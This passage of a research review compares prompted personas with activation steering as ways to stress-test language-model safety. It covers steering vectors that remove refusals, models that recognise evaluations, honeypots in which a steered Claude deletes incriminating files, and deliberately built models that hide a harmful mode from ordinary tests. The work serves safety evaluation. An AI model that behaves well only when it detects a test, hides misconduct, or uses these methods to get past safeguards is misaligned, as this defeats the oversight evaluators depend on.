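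Low conscientiousness gave the opposite contrast on the same plagiarism request. With the prompt, the model sounded like a careless person. It played a vague, slightly bored character who wondered aloud why anyone would want to do this and offered some tips anyway. With steering, it gave a short refusal that showed little sign of a personality, "I'm not supposed to be able to help you with that."

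The Dark Triad composite failed in another way. When asked for code to help an attack get past a website's defences, the prompted model agreed and began to explain. The steered model produced incoherent text in a heavily stylised voice and no code. Llama Guard labelled both responses unsafe, so each counts as one failure, although only the prompted model's response would help an attacker.

The researchers also sorted unsafe responses by type. Under steering, 56% of Llama's unsafe responses complied without hedging, while 99% of Gemma's included a disclaimer. Prompted failures on both models usually came with a disclaimer or in the voice of the persona. In code and misinformation, the most common pattern was a warning followed by compliance.

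Among the violence responses that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, 38% counted as refusals, more than in any other domain. Some of these may have included harmful content despite refusing. Llama Guard probably mislabelled others, which would make the ASRs for violence too high. Such errors are a reason not to rely on small differences between domains.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, which in principle gives them a chance to detect a harmful request, whatever their persona. To test this, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained from a Qwen model, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They gave each model ten personas and 20 requests per domain.

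Reasoning did not prevent prompted failures. Averaged over system prompts and few-shot prompts, the ASR was 17.9% for the DeepSeek model and 15.2% for QwQ. System prompts alone gave 21.5% and 23.3%, about the same range as for the standard models. Few-shot prompts lowered the ASR to 14.3% for DeepSeek and, in a larger drop, to 7.3% for QwQ.

The researchers raised the steering coefficient to 4.0 to get a measurable effect on these larger models. The DeepSeek model then showed the same reversal as Llama. The Conscientious Cooperator reached 60.0%, the highest of any steered persona and far above its 6.3% when prompted. The Dark Triad composite reached 25.6% and low conscientiousness 9.4%. In a smaller check at a coefficient of 1.0, the Cooperator was also more dangerous than low conscientiousness.

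The neutral persona makes the other DeepSeek results harder to interpret. Its ASR in the steering experiment was 28.8%, and the researchers take this as a sign that the high coefficient raises unsafe output regardless of persona. But their formula adds a vector only for traits set high or low, and the neutral persona has no such traits. Unless they added something else, 28.8% is the unsteered model's ASR in this set-up. The eight steered personas other than the Cooperator averaged about 17%, so most of the vectors may have made the model safer.

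On QwQ, steering had little visible effect. The ASR was 9.3% overall and 9.4% for the neutral persona, and the Cooperator did not stand out. The paper therefore shows one clear reversal on a standard model, a second on a reasoning model, and a weaker one on Qwen3.5-9B that the authors don't emphasise.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the chains of thought, using a program that matched phrases typical of behaviours such as recalling a rule or changing course towards refusal. QwQ's reasoning contained more matches of both kinds than DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek reasoned at greater length. They tentatively propose that returning to safety rules protects a model better than thinking for longer. This is only a hypothesis, because the comparison covers just two models, which also differ in their training, and nobody checked the phrase-matching against human readers.

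### The conclusion and its limits

Li and colleagues conclude that testing with a single method is incomplete. A developer who tests personas only through prompts may find the same ranking on every model and be reassured, but that ranking doesn't carry over to steering. They recommend testing each model separately under steering. They also suggest measuring the angle between a trait vector and the refusal direction to quickly identify personas that need closer attention. They warn against treating reasoning as a substitute for other safeguards.

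The ASRs alone support the practical part of this conclusion. For Llama, a prompt-only test would have passed a persona that fails on most harmful requests when steered, which matters to a developer who plans to set personalities by steering. For Gemma, a steering-only test would have missed the 53.3% ASR of the prompted psychopath. Supporting the further claim that the two methods expose different weaknesses would require results for individual requests, but the paper publishes only rates for personas and domains.

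The researchers acknowledge several limits. The checks on strength cover only Llama and do not fully separate the effect of the method from other differences between a prompt and a vector. The garbled responses at high coefficients are another limit. The geometric account works for single traits on Llama but does not yet predict results for combined traits or other models. The researchers tested only open-weight models, single-turn requests and extreme personalities, so milder traits or longer conversations might give different results.

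### Evidence from other researchers

The paper dates from April 2026. It appears to have no later or peer-reviewed version, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison independently, though other researchers have tested parts of it.

Zhong and Li (2026) ran the closest test of the steering result in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona reduced its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate dropped from 69.0% to 31.9%. This confirms that a persona vector can remove nearly all of Llama's refusals, although a compliance vector is a more obvious candidate for this than a conscientiousness vector. They did not compare steering with a prompted persona.

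Zhong and Li also separated real compliance from broken output, which a single ASR cannot do. Of the steered Llama responses, 42.2% got past the model's refusals and 56.2% were degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly harmful. Llama Guard labelled 41.9% of the responses unsafe, but the success rate was only 7.0% under a stricter judge that scores how harmful a response is. They applied their vector at one late layer with a larger coefficient, so more of the text may have broken down than in the Cooperator's case. Still, the sixfold gap between judges on the same responses is a reason to check the 81.8% with a second judge that measures how useful the answers are.

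*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited vectors built with contrastive activation addition and found that they reliably changed the success rates of jailbreaks. This supports the idea that a vector made for another purpose can affect safety. In the audit, the effects were larger in larger models, but in the persona experiment, Qwen3.5-27B was less vulnerable to steering than Qwen3.5-9B.

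*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined a method that applies persona vectors during fine-tuning to limit how far a model picks up an unwanted trait. The side effects on safety were mostly beneficial, except for sycophancy on a Llama model.

The Cooperator's traits have even been used to defend models against harmful requests. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained models on 66 short statements about conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The models were trained to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while an optimiser altered their activations to push them towards agreeing. On Qwen3-8B, the ASR fell to nearly zero for plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak, although the training contained no harmful requests. The model also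 refused 66% of harmless prompts that looked toxic, up from 53%. The same training reduced ASRs on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model that steering made so compliant.

This training is very different from adding a fixed vector, because it changes the model's weights and teaches it to resist disturbance. Still, its results make it unlikely that conscientiousness and agreeableness reduce refusals by themselves. The vector that Li and colleagues extracted from pairs of sentences may have carried something besides those traits, such as a general readiness to do what the user asks.

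## Other cases in which one method finds what the other misses

Li and colleagues varied the model's personality. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues had earlier varied the model's impression of its user, also using both prompts and steering. They too found that steering got past refusals that prompts describing the user did not.

### The personality of the user

The main experiment used Llama 2 13B chat, an older Meta model. Llama refused all the harmful requests in a public benchmark, so the researchers had another language model reword them to sound less harmful, and set aside 100 of the reworded requests for testing. With no persona, Llama answered 39% of these.

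The researchers used a language model to judge whether each request was answered, counting any reply that began to answer it or showed willingness to. Human raters agreed only moderately about this (Krippendorff's α of 0.415, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Adding the model to the group of raters lowered α to 0.378, so it was about as reliable as another human rater, though neither was very reliable.

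They described four well-meaning user personas (curious, altruistic, law-abiding and uninterested in power) and their opposites. For the prompted version, they began each request with about 100 first-person statements that fitted the persona. For the steered version, they turned the same statements into yes-or-no questions, built a CAA vector from the activations for the two answers, and added or subtracted it at every token in one layer. They tried 18 layers and used layer 13, where steering was most effective.

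Prompts describing the user mostly made Llama more cautious. Most of the unflattering descriptions lowered the response rate, and of the flattering ones only curiosity raised it significantly. The researchers suspect that the model distrusts users who praise themselves. Prompted personas also made it refuse harmless requests, which the researchers could check because about 10% of the reworded requests had lost their harmful meaning. Steering was more selective and could raise the response rate as well as lower it. The largest increase, from 39% to 52%, came from subtracting the vector for a selfish user.

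Without any persona, telling the model to comply had almost no effect on refusal, and subtracting a refusal vector raised the response rate by 7.7% of its baseline value, to about 42%. An evaluator who steered only with the refusal vector, the obvious choice, would have missed most of the selfishness vector's effect.

This resembles the reversal with the Conscientious Cooperator, where steering towards a kind and orderly character also weakened refusals. The parallel is loose because a model might have some reason to trust a well-meaning user more, but its own conscientiousness should not make it more willing to help with a crime.

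Steering's advantage here is also modest, at 13 more requests out of 100. That figure comes from the best of many vectors at the best of 18 layers, while each prompted persona had only one form.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues raised the response rate to 56%, slightly higher than with steering, by converting activations from layers after 13 directly into the first word of the reply, skipping the layers in between. They conclude that safety training leaves harmful content in the earlier layers even when the finished reply is a refusal.

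### Behaviours that suit one method or the other

Evaluators may also test behaviours other than refusal. Bas and Novak compared prompting and steering on 50 behaviours, and scored how strongly each reply showed the target behaviour, whether or not it was harmful. The 50 included personality traits, public figures and a group of "misalignment behaviours", such as deception, manipulation, sycophancy, power-seeking and the Dark Triad traits. The two methods performed almost equally on the misalignment group on Llama 3.1 8B, with steering averaging 71.3 out of 100 and prompting 69.4.

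The average combines very different results for individual behaviours. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting for hallucination (made-up claims), and it also scored higher for power-seeking and sycophancy. But it scored lower than a prompt for psychopathy on the same model, and probably for other behaviours in the group too, since otherwise the average would have risen further.

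Steering did worse than prompting on stock characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, scoring 67.1 against 88.7. On some roles, including the doctor, it scored 40 to 60 points lower. On formatting, steering could make the model use double spacing, but it was often worse than an ordinary instruction at making the model write in capitals.

Bas and Novak explain this by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A vector can push the model towards a tendency it already has, but can't supply knowledge that a role requires, such as a pirate's vocabulary. This fits most of the results, though not those for psychopathy. If the explanation is right, steering should be good at bringing out general tendencies such as dishonesty, and prompting should be better at eliciting failures that depend on a detailed role or situation.

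The hallucination result needs care. Steered replies averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, Llama and GPT. A model that has lost track of the question may make things up for that reason alone, and the paper reports no random-direction control that would separate the two effects. Nor does the sycophancy result carry over to every model, since Panickssery and colleagues found that steering had little effect on it in Llama 2. (The paper also describes fine-tuning as a third method, but gives no scores for it.)

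Steering aimed at one behaviour can also bring out others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the effects on 18 datasets, which cover refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They call the unintended change *entanglement* and calculate it as

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2},$$

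where P is the set of datasets that the steering was not aimed at, and $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset d. Squaring the changes means that improvements and deteriorations both count.

Steering the models to stop refusing changed their scores on almost every other kind of behaviour. Social behaviour worsened most consistently, with the models becoming more sycophantic and more likely to prolong a conversation unnecessarily. Llama also became much more likely to agree with toxic statements about groups of people and did much worse on simple moral dilemmas, while Qwen hardly changed on either. The only test unaffected was a set of expert-level reasoning questions.

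An evaluator who steers a model and then counts only harmful compliance will miss these side effects. The same results are a reason for caution about failures found by steering, because a model's new sycophancy may be a side effect of a vector aimed at something else. Siu and colleagues did not test prompts, so their work can't show whether a role or a jailbreak has similar side effects.

Siu and colleagues also found that the choice of steering method matters as much as the decision to steer. Two methods that ablate the refusal direction closed more than half of the gap between the model's normal compliance and full compliance, except on Gemma. CAA did poorly: on Llama, the ratio of its intended effect to its entanglement was 0.90, compared with 7.91 for the better ablation method. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also got a weak refusal vector from CAA. CAA's poor result may be partly due to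 a filter that Siu and colleagues used to reject any setting that changed the model's responses to ordinary instructions too much. Without the filter, steering was more effective against refusal, but entanglement often more than doubled.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is a problem that better prompts may not solve. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. An evaluator can rewrite the scenario many times, but any version may still contain something that reveals it is a test. A low failure rate would then show only that the model had recognised the scenarios.

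Models do have the information they would need to behave differently in tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and found that these could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. The classifiers also recognised current safety evaluations as tests. These results don't show that Llama uses this information to change its behaviour.

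Models' recognition of tests has already affected published assessments. Anthropic chose not to report full results for one set of scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that they were tests, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

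Counting how often a model says it may be in a test is not a reliable measure of how often it recognizes one. The UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites these figures as a reason to study recognition that a model does not put into words.

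Steering can avoid this problem because an evaluator can leave the prompt unchanged and suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied that model, describes an attempt to do this with 14 vectors. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers made the other four by subtracting the activations for one short text from those for another, for example a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing and a statement that it is having a conversation. They steered away from each vector at every token, and tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly degrading the text.

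The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave for its own benefit. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Unsteered replies that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered away from evaluation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9%, and usually 0–5% |
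| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the vectors made the model mention tests less often. As a control, the researchers used ten random autoencoder vectors of the same length as the other autoencoder vectors. These reduced the mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the results. The control is a weaker comparison for the four text-based vectors, because their lengths varied.

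In one honeypot, company emails revealed that a scan would soon uncover the model's misconduct and that the model could delete the files first without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the testing vector, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unsteered model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. However, when Claude misbehaves on such tests without steering, it usually discusses whether it should. The steered model did not, and according to the system card, the vector may simply have degraded its reasoning.

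Anthropic also steered the model during 50 longer conversations in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. Some vectors made it behave worse, mostly by making it follow harmful instructions rather than pursue its own goals. None of these experiments made the final model misbehave more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests but also has other causes. This seems fair, although steering can remove only the recognition that the chosen vectors capture.

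A later replication raises doubts about the controls. The UK AI Security Institute applied the same approach to GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. According to gentic.news, steering vectors about unrelated subjects changed the rate of blackmail as much as the evaluation vectors did. This account is second-hand and is weak evidence by itself. If it is correct, a rise in misbehaviour after steering does not show that evaluation awareness had been suppressing the misbehaviour, at least in that model. Anthropic's random vectors did not have this effect, but ten vectors on one model are a small sample.

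Other experiments that steered test awareness have given mixed results. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering open reasoning models towards or away from recognising a test changed how often they complied with harmful requests, and Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in self-preserving answers when steering suppressed evaluation awareness in two models. This check was not possible on Claude Haiku 4.5 because outsiders cannot access its activations. Haiku showed signs of awareness in 42.6% of cases and had a low self-preservation rate of 12.7%, so it may have little self-preservation bias, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

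The results may be mixed partly because evaluation awareness takes several forms. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) sorted Qwen3-32B's reasoning by what the model thought the user was testing. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the test was about its boundaries. To check whether the reasoning affected the behaviour, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted thoughts of either kind at the start of the model's reasoning, and compliance moved in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. A vector that suppresses both kinds of thought could therefore raise or lower the failure rate, depending on which kind it suppresses more.

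In all these experiments, the researchers have to guess whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to reveal this by putting a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. They also trained it not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. Their model is a *model organism*, which is a model trained to have a certain property so that researchers can study that property under controlled conditions.

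With this organism, prompting was the stronger method. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 0.0% of answers without a system prompt. The rate was 5.0% when a system prompt told the model that it was an X100, the fictional kind of model that its training documents described as using the sign, and 94.3% when the prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation. Steering the organism towards and away from evaluation, with vectors 10% to 12% as long as the model's activations, changed the rate less than the prompts did. However, in a set of scenarios where the model acts as an agent inside a company, stating that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%.

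They then tested whether ten directions in activation space, including the one they had steered with and one from Anthropic, could predict which answers would contain the sign. None did so reliably. This casts some doubt on the steering experiments, which assume that such directions correspond to the model's recognition of a test. But Bajwa and Poesio found with other behaviours that a direction can be poor for detection and still work for steering, so the result doesn't refute the experiments.

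Steering gave a more encouraging result on an earlier model organism. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are notes about kinds of data, to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering the model towards ordinary use made it add them less often. The experimenters knew how the model behaved when it was not being tested, so they could tell that steering had moved it in the right direction.

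### Models built to pass ordinary tests

Nobody knows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves outside tests, so the number of failures that steering missed or created is also unknown. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* by building a weakness into a model themselves.

They started from three small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each, they fine-tuned a harmful copy that complied with harmful requests. They then compared the average activations of the copy and the original at the last token of harmful prompts, in a middle layer k, and took the unit vector $\hat d$ pointing from the original to the copy. From this they made a fixed "nudge",

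$$h_k' = h_k + 0.06\,\rho\,\hat d,$$

where ρ is the average length of the original model's activations in that layer. The nudge is therefore a steering vector about 6% as long as a typical activation.

Next they trained what they call a *dissociated* model, which should behave like the original but resemble the harmful copy internally. The training rewarded it for refusing harmful requests, for complying with them when the nudge was present, and for choosing words much as the original did. It also made the model's internal state in the middle layers more like the harmful copy's, even when the model refused.

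Ordinary tests did not expose it. The dissociated models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals did. With a fixed set of jailbreak templates, the dissociated Llama was more vulnerable than its original, but the dissociated Gemma was less vulnerable, so the templates were not a reliable test. A classifier that uses activations to distinguish refusals from compliant replies also gave nearly identical scores to the original and dissociated versions.

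Interventions on the activations clearly distinguished the original model from the dissociated model. Each cell in the table gives the rate of harmful compliance for the original model, then for the dissociated one.

| Test | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Steering at 6% strength | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| Optimised change to activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
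| Activations copied into the original | 0%, 17% | 2%, 55% | 13%, 43% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a random direction of the same length. This left the dissociated Gemma and Llama at their normal rates and Qwen close to its normal rate. Random versions of the optimised change produced harmful compliance in at most 12% of cases.

The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained the models to comply when a vector of just this kind is added, and they describe the result as confirmatory. The optimised change is better evidence. A program searched for a small change to the activations that would make the model comply, in the same layer and with the same size limit as the steering vector, but without being given the vector's direction.

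The last row of the table reports *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers copied the dissociated model's activations at the nudged layer for 60 harmful prompts into the original model, whose later layers then produced the reply. As a control, they copied in the original model's own activations. The original model wrote fluent harmful replies far more often with the dissociated model's activations than with its own. So on some prompts that the dissociated model refuses, its middle layers carry a harmful continuation that its later layers turn into a refusal.

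The fixed prompts missed the weakness that steering found, but prompts optimised by a program could also reach it. The researchers ran an automated prompt search on Llama, with 25 requests and the same settings for both versions. It succeeded on 52% of requests with the dissociated model and 16% with the original. Among the successful searches for a compliant opening, the typical one took 21 steps on the dissociated model and 166 on the original.

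Jiang and colleagues present their models as proof that such a weakness can exist, but they don't claim that ordinary training produces it. They ran the same tests on five released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including one whose safety training had been deliberately removed. Among the other four, only Qwen2.5-7B complied more often when steered in the harmful direction (16 of 60 requests, or 27%) than in a random one (8 of 60). The constructed models complied far more often, with 83% to 96% of requests.

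### The cases side by side

| Case | What prompting found | What steering found | Was the true weakness known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression of the user, Llama 2 13B (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | Mostly more refusals. Only a curious user raised the response rate significantly. | Response rate up from 39% to 52% | No |
| 50 behaviours, Llama 3.1 8B (Bas and Novak) | Stronger stock characters and public figures | Stronger hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy, with less relevant replies | No. The researchers chose the target behaviours but had no independent measure of the model's tendencies. |
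| Removal of refusal, three models (Siu and colleagues) | Not tested | More sycophancy on all three, and worse moral judgement on Llama | No |
| Honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | No misaligned actions in 100 scenarios | Misaligned actions in up to 8–9% | No |
| Hidden recognition of tests, Qwen3.5-27B (Donnelly and colleagues) | Marker up from 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench | Smaller changes than with prompts | Yes, by training |
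| Dissociated models (Jiang and colleagues) | Nothing consistent with fixed prompts. Automated search reached 52% on Llama, compared with 16% for the original. | 83% to 96% compliance, compared with 0% to 17% for the originals | Yes, by training |

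## Whether the two methods act through the same internal mechanism

Steering and automated prompt search both got past refusals that direct requests did not in the dissociated Llama that Jiang and colleagues built. Researchers have examined activations to find out whether the two methods did this in the same way.

A prompt and a steering vector could share a mechanism to different degrees. They might put the model into the same internal state, produce different states that both have a weak refusal component, or have little in common until the model generates the first words of its reply. The evidence is mostly against identical states, but the looser kinds of overlap remain possible.

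### How similar the activations are

Li and colleagues recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations for three single-trait personas under system prompts, few-shot prompts and steering, using ten requests from each of two domains. They computed the cosine similarity between the activations under each pair of methods at layers 8 to 24.

| Persona | System and few-shot prompts: average | System prompt and steering: average | System and few-shot prompts: lowest layer | System prompt and steering: lowest layer |
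|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| High agreeableness | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| High neuroticism | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Few-shot prompts and steering also had average similarities of about 0.5. The lowest values for steering came at layers 21 to 23, well after the last steered layer, so the model's later layers must have widened the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt share a mechanism and that steering moves the activations differently.

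The steering coefficient makes this conclusion less secure. The experiment that produced the 82% ASR used a coefficient of 1.0, but the cross-method visualisations used 4.0, according to the paper's appendix, and the cosines appear to come from the same runs as the visualisations. Li and colleagues report that steering moved the activations three to five times as far from the baseline as either kind of prompt did. If that distance is proportional to the coefficient, steering at 1.0 would move them about as far as a prompt does.

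A stronger push also lowers the cosine, even when its direction stays the same. Suppose steering moves an activation at right angles to itself, by s times its own length. The cosine between the old and new activations is then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to s ≈ 1.73. At a quarter of that strength, s ≈ 0.43 and the cosine rises to 0.92, as high as any average for the two kinds of prompt. A cosine of 0.15 would rise to about 0.52. Real layers don't respond in proportion to steering strength, so these figures are not estimates of what Li and colleagues would have found at a coefficient of 1.0. But the difference in coefficient alone could explain much of the gap.

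The high similarity between the two kinds of prompt is also weaker evidence than it looks. The few-shot prompts included the same persona description as the system prompts, and even unrelated prompts may leave most of an activation unchanged. With the neutral persona, the cosine similarity between activations with and without the system prompt was 0.98. Two prompts that moved the activations slightly in opposite directions could therefore still have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Subtracting the baseline activation from each condition and comparing the changes would be more informative.

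The three personas did not include the Conscientious Cooperator, whose reversal most needs explaining. Two of the three failed less often with steering than with a system prompt.

### Alignment with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the angle between each trait's steering vector and the refusal direction. If the cosine is negative, steering towards the high end of the trait also pushes the activations away from refusal, while steering towards the low end pushes them towards it by the same amount. The table gives the mean cosine over layers 8 to 24 on Llama, with the steered ASRs for both ends of each trait.

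| Trait | Mean cosine with refusal | Steered ASR, high end | Steered ASR, low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The order of the steered ASRs roughly fits this explanation. For four of the five traits, the end that points away from the refusal direction has the higher ASR. The exception is extraversion, whose vector is almost perpendicular to that direction. Across all ten personas in the table, the correlation between alignment with the refusal direction and steered ASR is about −0.82, although the ten come from only five independent vectors.

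It is much less successful at explaining how high the ASRs are. With no vector added, Llama's ASR was about 4%. The five vectors that push towards refusal should have kept it there or lowered it, but all ten vectors raised it, to an average of 53%. The low-conscientiousness vector pushes towards refusal more strongly than any other in the table, yet the model still failed on 29.5% of requests with it. The Reckless Antagonist's high steered ASR raised the same problem.

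Something besides refusal alignment must therefore have caused a large share of the failures. Any vector of this size may disrupt the model's refusals, whatever its direction. A control using random directions would measure this effect, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

The vectors for conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness may also share a component, such as eagerness to help, that might make the model comply without having much effect on the refusal direction itself. Their pairwise cosines are between 0.41 and 0.44, and steering towards the high end of these traits gave the three highest ASRs in the table.

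Whether conscientiousness is the trait most opposed to refusal depends partly on which layers one averages. Li and colleagues steered only layers 8 to 15, where the mean cosine is −0.170 for conscientiousness and −0.161 for agreeableness. Agreeableness is the more opposed of the two at each layer from 8 to 12. Conscientiousness is clearly more opposed in the table because of later layers, where they added no vectors.

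The direct push away from refusal is also fairly small. At a coefficient of 1.0, the refusal components of the conscientiousness vectors add up to about −1.4 across the eight steered layers, if the model neither amplifies nor cancels them along the way. Before it is scaled to unit length, the refusal direction has a length of 2.5 at layer 8 and 7.7 at layer 24. If Li and colleagues built it in the usual way, this length is the average gap between harmful and harmless requests, and the vectors would close only part of that gap.

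Results on Qwen3.5-9B also show that alignment isn't enough by itself. The cosines for all five traits had the same signs as on Llama, but steering towards high conscientiousness gave an ASR of only 3.5%, close to the 2.8% for a neutral prompt. The vectors may have been too weak relative to the model's activations, or its refusals may depend less on this direction.

### Why no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation

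In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered activation almost surely can't be produced by any prompt, which means that the probability of a match is zero. The title refers to the function that takes a prompt and returns the activations it produces. This function would be surjective if its outputs covered every point of the target space.

Prompts are countable because each is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and a limited context window makes their number finite. The possible activations form a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so prompts can reach only isolated points in it. A prompt could therefore reproduce a steered activation only if the steering vector moved the activation from one of these points exactly onto another.

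To show that this almost never happens, take two prompts s and s′ and let a(s; Θ) be the activation that a model with weights Θ produces for s. In simplified form, Mishra and colleagues define

$$g(\Theta, v) = \big\lVert a(s';\Theta) - \big(a(s;\Theta) + v\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

The function g is zero only when s′ without steering gives exactly the same activation as s with the steering vector v. In common transformer designs, activations are a *real-analytic* function of the weights, meaning that the function equals its Taylor series near any point, so g is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero, much as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.

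The proof now needs only one case where g is not zero. Setting v to zero gives one, because Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. So for randomly chosen weights and a randomly chosen vector, the probability of a match between these two prompts is zero. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, and countably many zero probabilities add up to zero, so the probability that at least one pair matches is also zero.

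Real models and vectors aren't random, so Mishra and colleagues extend the result. Training starts from random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts still give different activations after a finite number of training steps. A difference-of-means vector depends on the weights, so g becomes a function of the weights alone, and Mishra and colleagues construct weights at which it is not zero. They also show that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the steered and natural activations almost surely differ at the next token.

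This rules out identical internal states, but it implies very little about behaviour. The theorem applies equally to a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which would leave every word of the reply unchanged. A match can also be arbitrarily close without being exact. Fractions are countable, so a real number picked at random from a continuous range is almost surely not a fraction, yet some fractions lie as close to it as one likes. Prompts of limited length can't come arbitrarily close to every activation, but some may come close enough to have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues leave this question for future work.

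The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Mishra and colleagues note that the proof doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers coarsely to save memory, but their experiments on one quantised Llama model gave similar results.

Some of their claims go further than the theorem, such as the claim that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. Their experiments include a counterexample if behaviour means complying with harmful requests. They made models begin their replies with a word that usually introduces a helpful answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the attack success rate from 39.7% to 98.1%, compared with 100% for steering. A model with additional adversarial training resisted the forced opening but not steering. They counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, a generous measure that probably explains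 the high starting figure. Still, two very different interventions stopped nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in practice, using three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families (0.5 to about 1 billion parameters). They steered the models away from refusal on ten harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on ten ordinary questions.

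Their first search used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no match at the first token for any prompt or model.

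The researchers then made the algorithm choose the nearest token at each position. In most cases it returned the original prompt, sometimes with small errors, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering. So steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt, but not towards those of another prompt of the same length. A longer prompt might have come closer, but SipIt can't find one because it assumes the prompt's length is known.

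The second search allowed longer prompts. The researchers placed up to 64 examples before each harmful request. Each example paired another harmful request with the steered model's answer to it. This is a form of *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The researchers then measured the distance between the activations with these examples and the steered activations without them.

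With 32 or 64 examples, the small Llama model refused less often, but its activations were further from the steered ones than when it saw no examples. On the other models, the distance also grew, but only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two methods get past refusal by different means.

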